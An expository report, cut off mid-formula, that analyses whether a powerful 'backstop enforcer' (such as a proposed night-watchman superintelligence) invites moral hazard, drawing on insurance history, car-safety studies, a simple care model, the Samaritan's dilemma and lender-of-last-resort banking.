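# Moral hazard under a backstop enforcer that guards against catastrophe

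## What a backstop enforcer is and why it might invite risk

A backstop enforcer is a body with overwhelming power that lets the people, firms or states beneath it run their own affairs and make their own mistakes, and steps in only when a catastrophe threatens. It resembles the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick made popular. A night-watchman state is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone. A backstop enforcer has a narrower job, because it leaves ordinary crime to others.

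Some writers on AI would give the job to a guardian AI, a superintelligence with deliberately limited duties. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences not aligned with it, while states would still deal with one-off murders. If the ASI detected an army preparing to invade a neighbour, it would warn the invader that the attack could not succeed and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

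An enforcer's mandate is the set of rules for when it acts, what it may do, and what it does to those who caused the danger. The trigger and the charge are the parts of the mandate that most affect how lower-level actors behave. The trigger is the level of danger at which the enforcer intervenes. The charge is all the harm an intervention does to the actor who caused it, including fines, losses and lost control. In the invasion example, the charge is the loss of the weapons and the failure of the campaign. Another enforcer with the same trigger might also remove the invader's government, which would be a far heavier charge.

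People take care partly because they fear disaster, and a reliable enforcer reduces that fear. Critics of central banks have long argued that the lender of last resort, the public body that lends to banks when nobody else will, creates a similar problem, because bankers who expect the loan take bigger risks. This effect is called moral hazard.

### Moral hazard and its origin in insurance

Moral hazard means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, and the word "hazard" to a dice game. The insurers saw moral hazard as a mixture of bad character and temptation, and they thought they could control it. They refused to cover people they judged to be of bad character, and they tried to write contracts that gave an honest owner no reason to want a fire.

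Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into economic theory in the 1960s. Economists wrote about incentives instead of character and temptation. Their models led to a gloomier conclusion than the insurers had reached, that insurance inevitably raises the frequency, size or cost of the losses it covers. In these models, even a careful person has less to gain from being careful when fully insured.

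Unenumerated's *Moral hazard and risk compensation* (2009), a blog post, gives the example of hikers who carried a rescue beacon in the wilderness. After a third rescue crew had made the party board its helicopter, one hiker said that without the device "we would have never attempted this hike." The hikers set out because the beacon let them call on other people's time, money and safety, even though it made the trail no easier.

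Baker doubts that the economists' model applies as widely as its users suppose. He points out that it assumes that money fully makes up for the loss, that the people who suffer the loss control what causes it, and that insurance institutions do nothing to offset the weaker incentive. The case of injured factory workers, for instance, fits none of these assumptions well. His review of the empirical literature also finds that insurance affects what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. People with health insurance go to the doctor more often, but they may not fall ill more often. The worry about a backstop enforcer concerns prevention, where moral hazard is less well documented.

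### Risk compensation

People also take more risk in response to added safety, whoever bears the cost of accidents. This is called risk compensation. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described the hypothesis that people "use up" the safety a device or law gives them. A driver who follows the car in front more closely because he has better brakes is compensating, even if he would pay for every dent himself.

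Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, distinguish moral hazard from risk compensation slightly differently, by who supplies the protection. In the standard case of moral hazard, a higher authority shields the actor. In risk compensation, one person chooses both the safeguard and the risk, as when someone buys condoms and then takes more sexual risks. They admit that public policy blurs the distinction, since a government may decide whether to provide the safeguard at all. A backstop enforcer fits their account of moral hazard because it is by definition a higher authority. It could also produce risk compensation, since a state might adopt a dangerous technology because the world had become safer in general, without expecting others to bear the losses.

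Risk compensation and moral hazard call for different judgments. If I bear all the losses from my own accidents and use added safety to try a harder climb, I have traded one good for another, and nobody else has grounds to complain. In *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, the legal scholar Reynolds applies a version of this reasoning to climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. He argues that the result could be a net benefit even if people cut emissions less because such engineering was available. Moral hazard is harder to excuse because some of the losses fall on people who had no say in the risk.

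How much of the added safety people use up by taking more risks is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it most closely in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after American safety regulation began. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, made new estimates and also found that drivers gave back some of the gain, but the engineering effect of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh the change in driving. The political scientist Adolph (2019), in *Misapplying moral hazard*, cites later work in which seat belt laws made belt users drive more carefully, and he would drop the seat belt example from economics lessons. Reynolds, surveying moral hazard and risk compensation together, calls the general evidence inconclusive. Whether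 a safeguard is worth having therefore depends on whether the added risk-taking outweighs the protection. For a backstop enforcer, that depends on how strongly each actor responds to the guarantee.

### The temptation of those in control

Some writing on AI uses "moral hazard" in another sense. In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the phrase for the temptation of those who direct an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) to use it in ways that everyone else would regard as bad, such as declaring themselves God-Emperors. He warns that appointing overseers does not remove the problem, because they face the same temptation. He suggests that programmers and overseers should both have to agree before the system carries out a task. The agreement must bind in practice, which it would not do if the overseers could rebuild the technology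 in a month so that they alone controlled it.

This usage is closer to the fire insurers' mixture of character and temptation than to the economists' incentive. It also places the danger among those who hold the power, not among those who live under its protection. This report uses "moral hazard" only in the insurance sense and calls the misuse of power by an enforcer's controllers "abuse." The two problems are connected because a natural guard against abuse is to bind the enforcer to fixed, public rules, and every lower-level actor can learn from such rules exactly how far it can go before anyone intervenes.

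### Two opposite predictions

Suppose a laboratory works with dangerous viruses and a backstop enforcer stands ready to stop any outbreak. The director must decide how much to spend on sealed rooms, training and inspections. Without the enforcer, a leak could kill her staff and neighbours and force the laboratory to close, but with it a leak would probably do little harm. Each pound spent on containment therefore buys less protection than it did, and she has other uses for the money. The theory of moral hazard predicts that people in her position will take less care because they expect someone to save them.

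Now suppose that the enforcer also closes any laboratory whose work reaches the trigger, and that the director is not sure where the trigger lies. She may drop a safe line of vaccine research because it looks dangerous from outside. Over-restraint means giving up safe and useful activity for fear of the enforcer, whereas successful deterrence leads people to give up activity that really was too dangerous. A heavy penalty and a vague trigger each make over-restraint more likely. Over-restraint can also occur alongside moral hazard. The same director could skimp on containment in work that she thinks the enforcer will tolerate, and abandon sound work that she fears it will misread.

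Mountain rescue shows both pressures on a small scale. In *Too Safe to Be Safe*, Clark and Lee (1997) argue on theoretical grounds that government rescues on Mount McKinley in Alaska can lead to more deaths than there would be with no rescues at all. A rescue saves a climber in the short run, but over the years the prospect of rescue changes how people behave on the mountain, and the extra accidents can outnumber the lives saved. They add that no politician running the policy can propose a change, even if it would be in everyone's interest. The American Alpine Club has pointed to figures that seem to conflict with their argument. In *Rescue fees for climbers challenged by study*, an Associated Press report, Elliott writes that American mountaineering deaths and injuries were falling while the number of climbers rose. The club was campaigning on rescue fees at the time, and a falling total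 cannot show how many deaths and injuries there would have been without rescues. Still, if the Clark and Lee effect were strong, deaths and injuries should have risen.

Evidence for the opposite pressure comes from climbers who expect a bill for being rescued. The Rocky Mountain Rescue Group's *No Charge for Rescue* explains that the team charges nothing because, in its direct experience, fear of a bill delays and complicates rescues. The Mountain Rescue Association's *What is MRA's position on charging for search and rescue?* likewise says that nobody should feel they must put off a call for help because of a possible charge. These climbers went up the mountain anyway and then avoided the rescuer, so theirs is not quite a case of over-restraint, which would mean giving up a safe activity. For an enforcer that guards against catastrophe, this response could be the worst of all, because the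 enforcer would hear of a danger late or not at all.

### Insurers, rescuers and punishers

Whether a backstop enforcer invites risk depends largely on what it does about the loss and the person who caused it. In a house fire, the fire brigade is a rescuer that tries to prevent the loss or at least halt it, while the insurer pays for the damage afterward. If the owner set the fire, a court acts as punisher.

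Moral hazard is a theory about insurers, and it fits them best when money can replace what was lost. Adolph gives the sound example of flood insurance. Few households would put valuable houses on land that regularly floods unless someone had insured them against the loss. He thinks the argument weakens as soon as money cannot repair the loss. Insurance cannot compensate a driver for his own death, so it gives him no reason to risk it. If Adolph is right, an insurer against global catastrophe would hardly tempt anyone to take more risk, because no one would be left to collect.

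A backstop enforcer, however, is mainly a rescuer, and Adolph's objection has less force against a rescuer. The virus laboratory does not need compensation for a pandemic if it expects that no pandemic will happen. Adolph also argues that a modest reduction in the risk of death should not tempt a sensible person to take risks when the benefits are small. That seems right for a driver who might save two minutes, but a backstop enforcer offers a very large reduction in risk, and a government or a company may see a great deal to gain from a gamble. When actors grow careless because they have a good rescuer, attempted disasters (dangers that would have become disasters if nobody had stopped them) may increase while actual disasters do not. The carelessness then goes unnoticed until the rescuer fails.

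A punisher counters moral hazard by making those who take risks bear some of the consequences. Adolph remarks that a banker will be far less tempted to break the law if he expects prison when caught than if he expects a golden parachute. But a punisher that waits for a global catastrophe acts too late, since the guilty may be dead along with everyone else. It has to punish attempts and near misses, which are difficult to judge fairly. An actor who cannot tell how the punisher will judge a near miss has a reason to stay well away from anything that could look like one.

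Real enforcers mix these roles. In New Hampshire, an exhausted hiker left the trail for a luxury hotel without telling his family, and wardens searched for him overnight. Officials considered billing him, and a writer for AIER, an American institute for economic research, thought this made economic sense. A state that rescues people and then bills them is both a rescuer and a punisher. The night-watchman AI also has a mixed role. It is a free rescuer to the threatened country, which may therefore spend less on its own defence. It takes away the would-be invader's weapons, which gives the invader a reason to stay at home, though perhaps not a strong one if it can rebuild them and try again. The AI's mandate determines which of these incentives is larger.

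No backstop enforcer of this kind exists, so evidence about how people would behave under one has to come from similar but weaker arrangements. Banks, indebted governments, military allies and AI firms are useful cases because each may expect help from a stronger body if things go badly enough, and some have received it often enough for researchers to measure what happened next. An analogy with any of them holds only under four conditions, most of which follow from Baker's three assumptions. The actor must have real control over the danger. It must expect the stronger body to step in. The intervention must leave it with a smaller loss than it would otherwise have borne, even after the charge. And there must be no supervisor or rule already making up for the lost care, unless the analogy accounts for that effect.

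## How one actor responds to a guarantee

Economists treat a choice like the virus laboratory director's as a tradeoff between the burden of taking care and the losses that care prevents. A simple model of this tradeoff shows how much less care she takes under a guarantee and whether anyone ends up safer.

### What an attempted disaster costs the actor

Suppose the director buys e units of care at c per unit. If she bought none, the chance of an attempted disaster in a given year would be p0. Each unit cuts that chance by the same proportion, so e units reduce it to p0·exp(−k·e), where k measures how well care works. When k is 1, each unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance. She would lose L in a disaster. L counts only her own losses, so it includes the deaths of strangers only to the extent that she grieves for them or has to pay.

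The enforcer stops a share r of the attempts and imposes a charge F on her each time. An attempt therefore costs her (1−r)L + rF on average, because she suffers the disaster when the enforcer fails and pays the charge when it succeeds. She chooses e to make her total expected cost as small as possible:

c·e + p0·exp(−k·e)·[(1−r)L + rF]

It pays her to buy more care until the next unit costs as much as it saves. A little more care removes attempts at k times the rate at which they still occur, and each attempt she avoids saves her the sum in square brackets. Setting that saving equal to c gives the attempt rate she will accept:

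attempt rate = c / (k·[(1−r)L + rF])

The starting danger p0 does not affect the attempt rate the formula gives. A director with a more dangerous laboratory buys more care until she reaches the same rate. The formula holds only when that rate is below p0. If it is higher, even the first unit of care costs more than it saves, so she buys none and the attempt rate stays at p0.

Let c = 1, k = 1, L = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1. With no enforcer, the director loses 1,000 from each attempt and accepts a rate of 0.001, or an average of one attempt every thousand years. Now suppose an enforcer stops nine attempts in ten and charges nothing. Her average loss per attempt falls to 100, so she halves her care and accepts a rate of 0.01. The enforcer lets a tenth of these attempts through, which leaves a residual risk of 0.001, the same rate of disasters as before.

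| Share stopped (r) | Charge (F) | Care bought (e) | Attempt rate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.0053 | 0.00053 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 5.2 | 0.00053 | 0.000053 |

When the enforcer charges nothing, halving the share of attempts that gets through, 1−r, halves the disasters that follow from a given number of attempts. It also halves the director's expected loss from each attempt, so she takes less care and attempts double. Residual risk therefore stays at c/(kL) as the enforcer improves, until she takes no care at all, which happens at r = 0.99 in the example. A better enforcer reduces disasters only beyond that point.

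The director still benefits from the enforcer. Her total expected cost falls from 5.6 without it to 3.3 when r is 0.9 and to 1 when r is 0.99, and she can spend the difference on vaccine research. But she comes to depend on it. At r = 0.99 the enforcer faces a hundred times as many attempts as she would allow without it, and if it broke down, every attempt would become a disaster until she had rebuilt her containment. Overestimating the enforcer is also dangerous. If she believes it stops 99 attempts in 100 when it stops only 90, she spends nothing on care and the residual risk is 0.01, ten times what it would be with no enforcer.

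Even a small charge for each intervention prevents the cancellation. A charge of 100, a tenth of what a disaster would cost the director, nearly halves the residual risk when r is 0.9. When r is 0.99, the same charge reduces it to about 0.00009, because the director nearly always has to pay when she attempts something the enforcer guards against. If the charge equals L, she loses as much when the enforcer stops her as when the disaster happens, so she takes as much care as she would alone, and every attempt the enforcer stops is a net gain. If the charge is above L, she takes more care than she would alone. These figures leave out charges for safe activity after false alarms, which limit how large the charge should be.

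### How much rests on the exponential curve

When an enforcer gets better at stopping attempts, the director loses F instead of L on some attempts. She then takes less care if F is smaller than L, the same care if they are equal, and more if F is larger. The direction of this change is the same for any curve on which more care means fewer attempts.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that every unit of care removes the same proportion of the remaining danger. Suppose instead that each further unit removes a smaller proportion, so that the attempt rate is p0/(1+e). With the other numbers unchanged, the director accepts a risk of 0.01 when there is no enforcer. Under a free enforcer that stops nine attempts in ten, she lets the attempt rate rise to 0.032, and the residual risk is 0.0032. Her reduced care gives back some of the protection, but the risk of disaster still falls by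 about two-thirds.

A guarantee can also do harm. Suppose that ten units of care would make a leak impossible, and that the attempt rate is p0·(1−e/10)². Without an enforcer, the director buys 9.5 units and accepts a risk of 0.00025. With the same free enforcer as before, she buys five units, attempts rise a hundredfold, and the residual risk is 0.0025, ten times higher. She stops buying the units that would cut the remaining risk by the largest proportion. A laboratory that could all but rule out leaks by completing a known list of precautions may be in this position. The guarantee is more likely to help where the danger is open-ended and each new precaution removes less risk than the last.

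A guarantee does not reduce an actor's care if the actor would take none without it. If the director would lose only 5 from a leak, taking care is not worthwhile, so the attempt rate is 0.1 with or without an enforcer. An enforcer that stops nine in ten attempts therefore prevents nine in ten disasters.

### Greater ambition instead of less care

An actor can also respond to added safety by attempting something more dangerous. In *Notes on risk compensation*, trammell (2024), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, models an AI laboratory deciding how capable a system to build. People outside the laboratory do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses a capability level C. The chance that everyone survives is exp(−C/S). If everyone survives, the laboratory gets a benefit of C + v, where v is how much better it thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. Otherwise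 it gets nothing.

The laboratory's expected benefit is exp(−C/S)·(C + v), which is largest when C = S − v. If S is below v, the laboratory builds nothing. Otherwise the chance of survival is exp(−(1 − v/S)). If v is zero, that chance is about 37 percent no matter how much safety work anyone does, because the laboratory uses every improvement in safety to build more capability. If v is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, more safety work lowers the chance of survival once S exceeds v. With v = 1, survival is certain when S is 1, since the laboratory builds nothing, but the chance falls to 61 percent when S is 2 and 41 percent when S is 10.

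Safety work may lead a laboratory to accept a lower chance of survival, because doubling safety work (S) lets it double capability (C) at the same chance of survival. Trammell compares this to better technology for growing carrots, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. A government that wants people to eat more carrots should fund the technology, but people may then eat fewer potatoes. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total.

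Flying later became much safer, though, and the model can explain that too if capability has a ceiling. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so further safety gives a pilot little reason to take more risk. If the laboratory in the example gains nothing from capability above 9, it has no reason to increase capability further once S passes 10. More safety work then raises survival, from 41 percent at S = 10 to 91 percent at S = 100. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical, and thinks it explains why compensation seems stronger in NASCAR racing, where a little more speed can win a race, than in ordinary driving or flying. Compensation may be stronger still when developers race one another.

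The laboratory's response also depends on the shape of the survival curve. In reply to a comment, trammell replaced the exponential with 1 − C²/S and again found complete compensation when v is zero, with survival staying at two-thirds. But under S/(C+S), another curve trammell proposes, the laboratory gains from every increase in capability once S is greater than v, so it has no reason to stop short of a ceiling.

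The laboratory in this model bears its loss in full, so its response is risk compensation, not moral hazard. A backstop enforcer could cause both. An enforcer that halved each project's chance of catastrophe would have much the same effect as doubling S. But an enforcer may also forbid projects above a certain size, and that ceiling limits how far the laboratory can respond. Trammell suggests pairing safety work with a cap on capability for the same reason.

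A commenter on the post objected that this effect arises only if fear of an accident is already holding people back a good deal. He saw no such restraint in AI development in 2024 and thought it plausible that the world would continue at nearly full speed whatever the danger, in which case safety work is simply good. In reply, trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems offered much larger benefits and posed much larger dangers. The commenter also worried about disagreement over the size of the risk, because the developer who sees the least danger will press ahead. Under a backstop enforcer, the corresponding worry is that the actor with the most faith in the enforcer will press ahead.

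### What drivers did with safer cars

Fear of a crash makes American drivers at least a little more careful, and economists have argued for fifty years over how drivers responded when the law made their cars safer. In the 1960s the federal government required a set of safety features, which Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists as seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that without such devices about 20 percent more people would have died on the roads each year. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules and found no benefit. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens a chapter with the finding he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate."

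In Peltzman's data the rules saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. This is close to the model's result for a free enforcer, where there are more attempts, each does less harm, and total harm doesn't change. A guarantee may also shift harm onto people it doesn't protect. An enforcer that acts only against catastrophes doesn't protect the victims of smaller accidents, just as a seat belt doesn't protect the person a driver hits. If the director relaxes her containment because the enforcer would stop a pandemic, she may have more leaks that kill a technician or a neighbour but are too small to trigger the enforcer.

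Others soon challenged the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted it with research that found large reductions in deaths among people in cars, and noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published fatality figures. Crandall and Graham (1984) found a partial offset. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of an offset.

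Seat belt laws gave researchers a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency assumed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers compensate by driving less carefully. Anderson and colleagues repeated the study with 22 more years of data. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry of the same title, they linked "primary" belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

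The best modern evidence for a large offset is *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). The researchers followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom changed to a car with airbags and about 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the devices, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

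The data from Winston and colleagues hardly support so strong a conclusion. The original sample had only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the true effect could be zero or as large as engineers hoped. They also give two figures for what engineers had predicted, a 20 percent reduction in injuries in one passage and as much as 40 percent in a footnote. If 20 percent is right, the airbags did about what engineers expected and there is no offset to explain.

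Twenty years later, two of the same researchers argued in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) that the field measures the wrong thing, because crash tests and police reports cover only crashes. If wearing a belt makes a driver bolder, it might cause extra crashes, and comparing belted and unbelted crash victims could not reveal this. In crash-based research, belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, compared with around 10 percent in studies of whole states. They also note that belt use in the United States rose from about 70 percent in 2000 to about 92 percent in 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2 percent, though they admit that this comparison does not control for other influences.

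Compensation is only one possible reason for the gap. Careful people are more likely to buckle up, which makes belts look better in crash data than they are. A study of a law also measures its effect on everyone, including drivers who already wore belts and those who ignored the law. If a law raised belt use by 20 percentage points and a belt cut its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, deaths would fall by roughly a tenth even if nobody drove differently.

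In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman called his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stood by the theory, though, and said the remaining debate is about the size of the response in particular cases. trammell thinks the effect must exist at some level, since drivers would take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. The effect may also be slow to appear, because people need years to notice that their cars have become safer.

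On this evidence, drivers probably offset a modest part of the benefit of safety devices by taking more risks, and a complete offset looks unlikely. But ordinary drivers are near the ceiling in Trammell's sense, with only a few minutes to gain from recklessness, so they are a poor guide to how a government or company that could gain a great deal would behave.

### Why a guarantor cannot refuse to help

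The model takes r, the enforcer's readiness to act, as given. The enforcer could try to discourage carelessness by announcing that it will not rescue anyone who has skimped on care, but it would have to carry out this threat just when rescue was most needed.

The economist James Buchanan named this predicament the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A Samaritan can give or withhold aid, and the person who needs it can work or stay idle. The Samaritan would most like to help someone who works, but would still rather help an idler than leave him with nothing, so he does better by giving whatever the other person does. The recipient understands this, takes the aid and does not work. The Samaritan could escape the dilemma by refusing once or twice to establish a reputation, but someone he could have helped would suffer. Buchanan also considered handing the decision to an agent instructed to be tougher.

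Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its best-known form in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once there are enough houses, the government will find protecting them worth the cost. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams and levees. Economists call the policy of never protecting the plain time-inconsistent, because the best plan to announce beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

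The problem is worse for a backstop enforcer than for Buchanan's Samaritan. If the Samaritan refuses to help, the idler goes hungry. If an enforcer refuses to stop a virus because the laboratory was careless, people around the world who had nothing to do with the laboratory die. No one would believe a threat to do this, and the laboratory's director would be right to ignore it. If the designers somehow bound the enforcer to carry out the threat, they would have built an enforcer that lets catastrophes happen.

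A charge avoids much of this difficulty because the enforcer can stop the disaster first and collect afterwards. But the enforcer will still be tempted to relent. Once the danger has passed, a heavy charge can no longer prevent it and may close a laboratory that does useful work. An enforcer that considers only the present case will be inclined to let the director off, and the next director will notice. The enforcer needs a reason to think about the next case, such as a fixed rule or a reputation to protect.

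### When the enforcer can see the care

Economists use "moral hazard" in a stricter sense for cases where the insurer can see the loss but not how careful the insured person was, so it can pay only according to the loss. Steven Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) shows that an insurer in this position does best to leave the customer with part of the loss. If the insurer can observe care accurately and at little cost, the problem disappears, because it can offer full cover on terms that make care worthwhile.

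Suppose the enforcer stops nine attempts in ten, never charges for an intervention, and requires the director to buy the 4.6 units of care she would buy if she were alone. Complying would raise her total expected cost from 3.3 to 4.7. If inspectors always noticed a shortfall, a penalty of just over 1.4 would make her comply, and the residual risk would be 0.0001. If they noticed it one time in ten, the penalty would have to be a little over 14. To get the same care by charging only for interventions, the enforcer would have to charge 1,000 each time. The enforcer could instead subsidize care. Paying nine-tenths of the price of every unit would bring her back to an attempt rate of 0.001.

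Penalties for carelessness are also more credible than a refusal to help, because the inspector imposes them before anything has gone wrong, when no lives depend on leniency. Kydland and Prescott noted that a law against building on the flood plain would keep houses away. Such a law is easy to enforce because houses are easy to see.

The director's care is harder to see. Inspectors can count sealed rooms and read training records, but they cannot easily tell whether a tired technician checks the seal twice at the end of a night shift. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed that imperfect information is worth using if it reveals something about hidden effort that the outcome alone does not. A log of minor faults might do this. But if the enforcer punishes the director for the faults she records, she has a reason to stop recording them. The enforcer would do better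 to get such information from instruments or inspectors that the director does not control.

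## Lenders of last resort and deposit insurance

Governments have backed banks for about two centuries, and economists have had many chances to compare banks that had a guarantee with similar banks that did not. Bank supervisors also already have much of what an enforcer would need to monitor the virus laboratory, including inspectors, standard accounts and the power to close a firm.

### Bank runs

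A bank lets its depositors withdraw their money on any day but lends most of it for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £92 million and holds loans worth £100 million if kept until the borrowers repay, but only £85 million if they must all be sold this week. As long as few depositors withdraw, everyone gets paid. If most withdraw at once, the bank must sell its loans at the lower price, and the people at the back of the queue lose money. Even a depositor who thinks the loans are sound therefore does best, if she expects others to withdraw, to do so before them, and the resulting rush is called a bank run. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that such a bank has two self-sustaining outcomes. Depositors may withdraw only when they need the money, or they may all run because each expects the rest to.

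A lender of last resort lends a bank cash so that it does not have to sell assets. Once depositors trust that the cash will come, they have no reason to run, so the promise may work without any lending. *Lender of Last Resort* (Humphrey 1989) traces the name to Sir Francis Baring, who in 1797 called the Bank of England the "dernier resort" of other banks in a crisis. A deposit insurer instead reassures depositors by promising them their money whatever happens to the bank. With these promises in place, bankers know that they are less likely to face a run if they make bad loans.

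### Lend freely, at a high rate, on good collateral

In *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802), the banker and politician Henry Thornton warned that if the Bank of England relieved every country bank that got into trouble through rashness, it "might encourage their improvidence." He wanted relief to be slow and sparing enough that careless bankers still suffered for their mistakes, but not so slow that the whole economy suffered with them. He also noticed that any large bank in distress would claim that the public interest required its rescue. He proposed letting the bad bank fail and supplying money to the market around it so that the failure did not spread.

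Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out the lasting form of the lender-of-last-resort doctrine in *Lombard Street* (1873). Economists usually summarize his advice as a rule that, in a panic, a central bank should lend freely, at a high rate, on good collateral. Each part of the rule affects moral hazard differently.

Lending freely stops the panic, but on its own it would encourage recklessness. To limit this, Bagehot wanted the central bank to lend to anyone with good security, merchants as well as bankers, but not to the firm that had started the trouble. He also wanted it to announce this policy in advance, which calms depositors but also lets bankers anticipate the lending.

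The high rate is a charge in the sense of the model above, though a light one. If the bank in the example borrows £20 million for a month at two percentage points above the market rate, it pays about £33,000 in extra interest, which hardly matters to owners with £8 million at stake. A high rate gives bankers a reason to keep more cash and to try every other lender first. As Humphrey points out, it is also a rough test of soundness. Banks that can borrow in the market will, so one that pays the central bank's penalty rate has probably had trouble persuading private lenders. Banks therefore dislike anyone knowing that they have borrowed. Like climbers who fear a rescue bill, they may put off asking for help until they are in worse trouble. When news broke in September 2007 that the British bank Northern Rock had gone to the Bank of England for help, its depositors queued in the street to get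 their money out.

Requiring good collateral does more to limit moral hazard, because a banker whose loans are bad has nothing to pledge and so gets no help. A central bank that holds sound security also rarely loses money on the loan. But if it takes the best assets as security, the depositors or their insurer can claim only what remains and may lose money.

The strongest deterrent is the instruction to let insolvent banks fail, however large. Bagehot thought the central bank could refuse bad securities without making a panic worse, because the great majority of firms were sound and would borrow all they needed. Humphrey argues that Britain had no banking crises after 1866 because the Bank of England followed these principles. That record ended with Northern Rock.

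### Illiquid or insolvent

Bagehot's rule requires the central bank to distinguish an illiquid bank, which has enough assets to pay everyone but cannot quickly turn them into cash, from an insolvent one, which owes more than it owns. The bank in the example is worth £8 million more than it owes if it keeps its loans and £7 million less if it sells them now. Whether it is solvent therefore depends partly on whether the central bank lends to it. Bagehot recommended valuing collateral as in ordinary times, and accepting paper whose price had fallen only because of the panic. But officials in a panic cannot be sure how much of a fall in price is due to fear and how much to real losses.

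They also have little time, since a bank that asks for help on Friday may need an answer by Monday. Its loans have no market price that an inspector can look up. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, has called it a myth that a central bank can reliably tell the two kinds of bank apart under these conditions. The answer may still be disputed years later. American officials said they could not legally have saved the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 because it did not have enough good collateral. Laurence Ball, an economist who went through the records, argued in 2018 that it had plenty.

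History suggests that most banks that fail were already in real trouble. In *Failing Banks*, first circulated in 2024, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner followed most American commercial banks from 1863 onwards. Rising losses and growing reliance on expensive funding, both visible in simple published accounts, predicted failures even in the decades before deposit insurance, when runs were common. So a central bank that lent to every bank facing a run would mostly be lending to weak banks.

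Officials nevertheless have a reason to lean towards lending. Refusing a solvent bank does immediate, visible harm, while the harm from lending to an insolvent one appears later, partly as greater risk-taking by other bankers. A backstop enforcer would face the same imbalance whenever it had to judge whether a danger had reached its threshold for intervening.

### Deposit insurance as an option

A central bank that lends on good collateral expects to get its money back, but a deposit insurer takes on the loss when a bank cannot pay. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per account. In 2016 it guaranteed about $7 trillion of deposits with a fund of $75 billion, according to the policy brief *Stealing Deposits* (Jaremski and Calomiris, 2017).

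In 1977 the economist Robert Merton showed that a deposit guarantee is equivalent to the insurer giving the bank's owners an option to sell it the bank's assets for the amount the bank owes its depositors. If the assets are worth more than that, the owners keep the difference. If the assets are worth less, the owners, who have limited liability, walk away, and the insurer takes over the assets and pays the depositors in full.

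Suppose the bank with £92 million of deposits and £8 million of its owners' money can lend the whole £100 million in one of two ways. Safe loans would repay exactly £100 million, leaving the owners with £8 million. A property speculator would repay either £120 million or £70 million, with equal chances. That is a bad investment because it returns only £95 million on average. But the owners would keep £28 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of £14 million, so they do better by gambling. The insurer would have to cover a £22 million shortfall half the time, at an average cost of £11 million.

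Uninsured depositors would not accept this if they could see where their money was going. To make up for the chance of getting back only £70 million, they would demand a promise of £114 million. The owners would then keep £6 million half the time, an average of £3 million, and would prefer the safe loans. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at £8 million with or without insurance, but insurance removes the depositors' reason to watch the bank. The owners can then become reckless because depositors no longer restrain them, whereas the laboratory director became careless because the enforcer reduced her own losses.

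Merton put a price on the guarantee with the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had derived for options on shares. Let V be the value of the bank's assets, D the present value of its deposits, and σ the volatility of the assets over a year. A guarantee that lasts one year is worth

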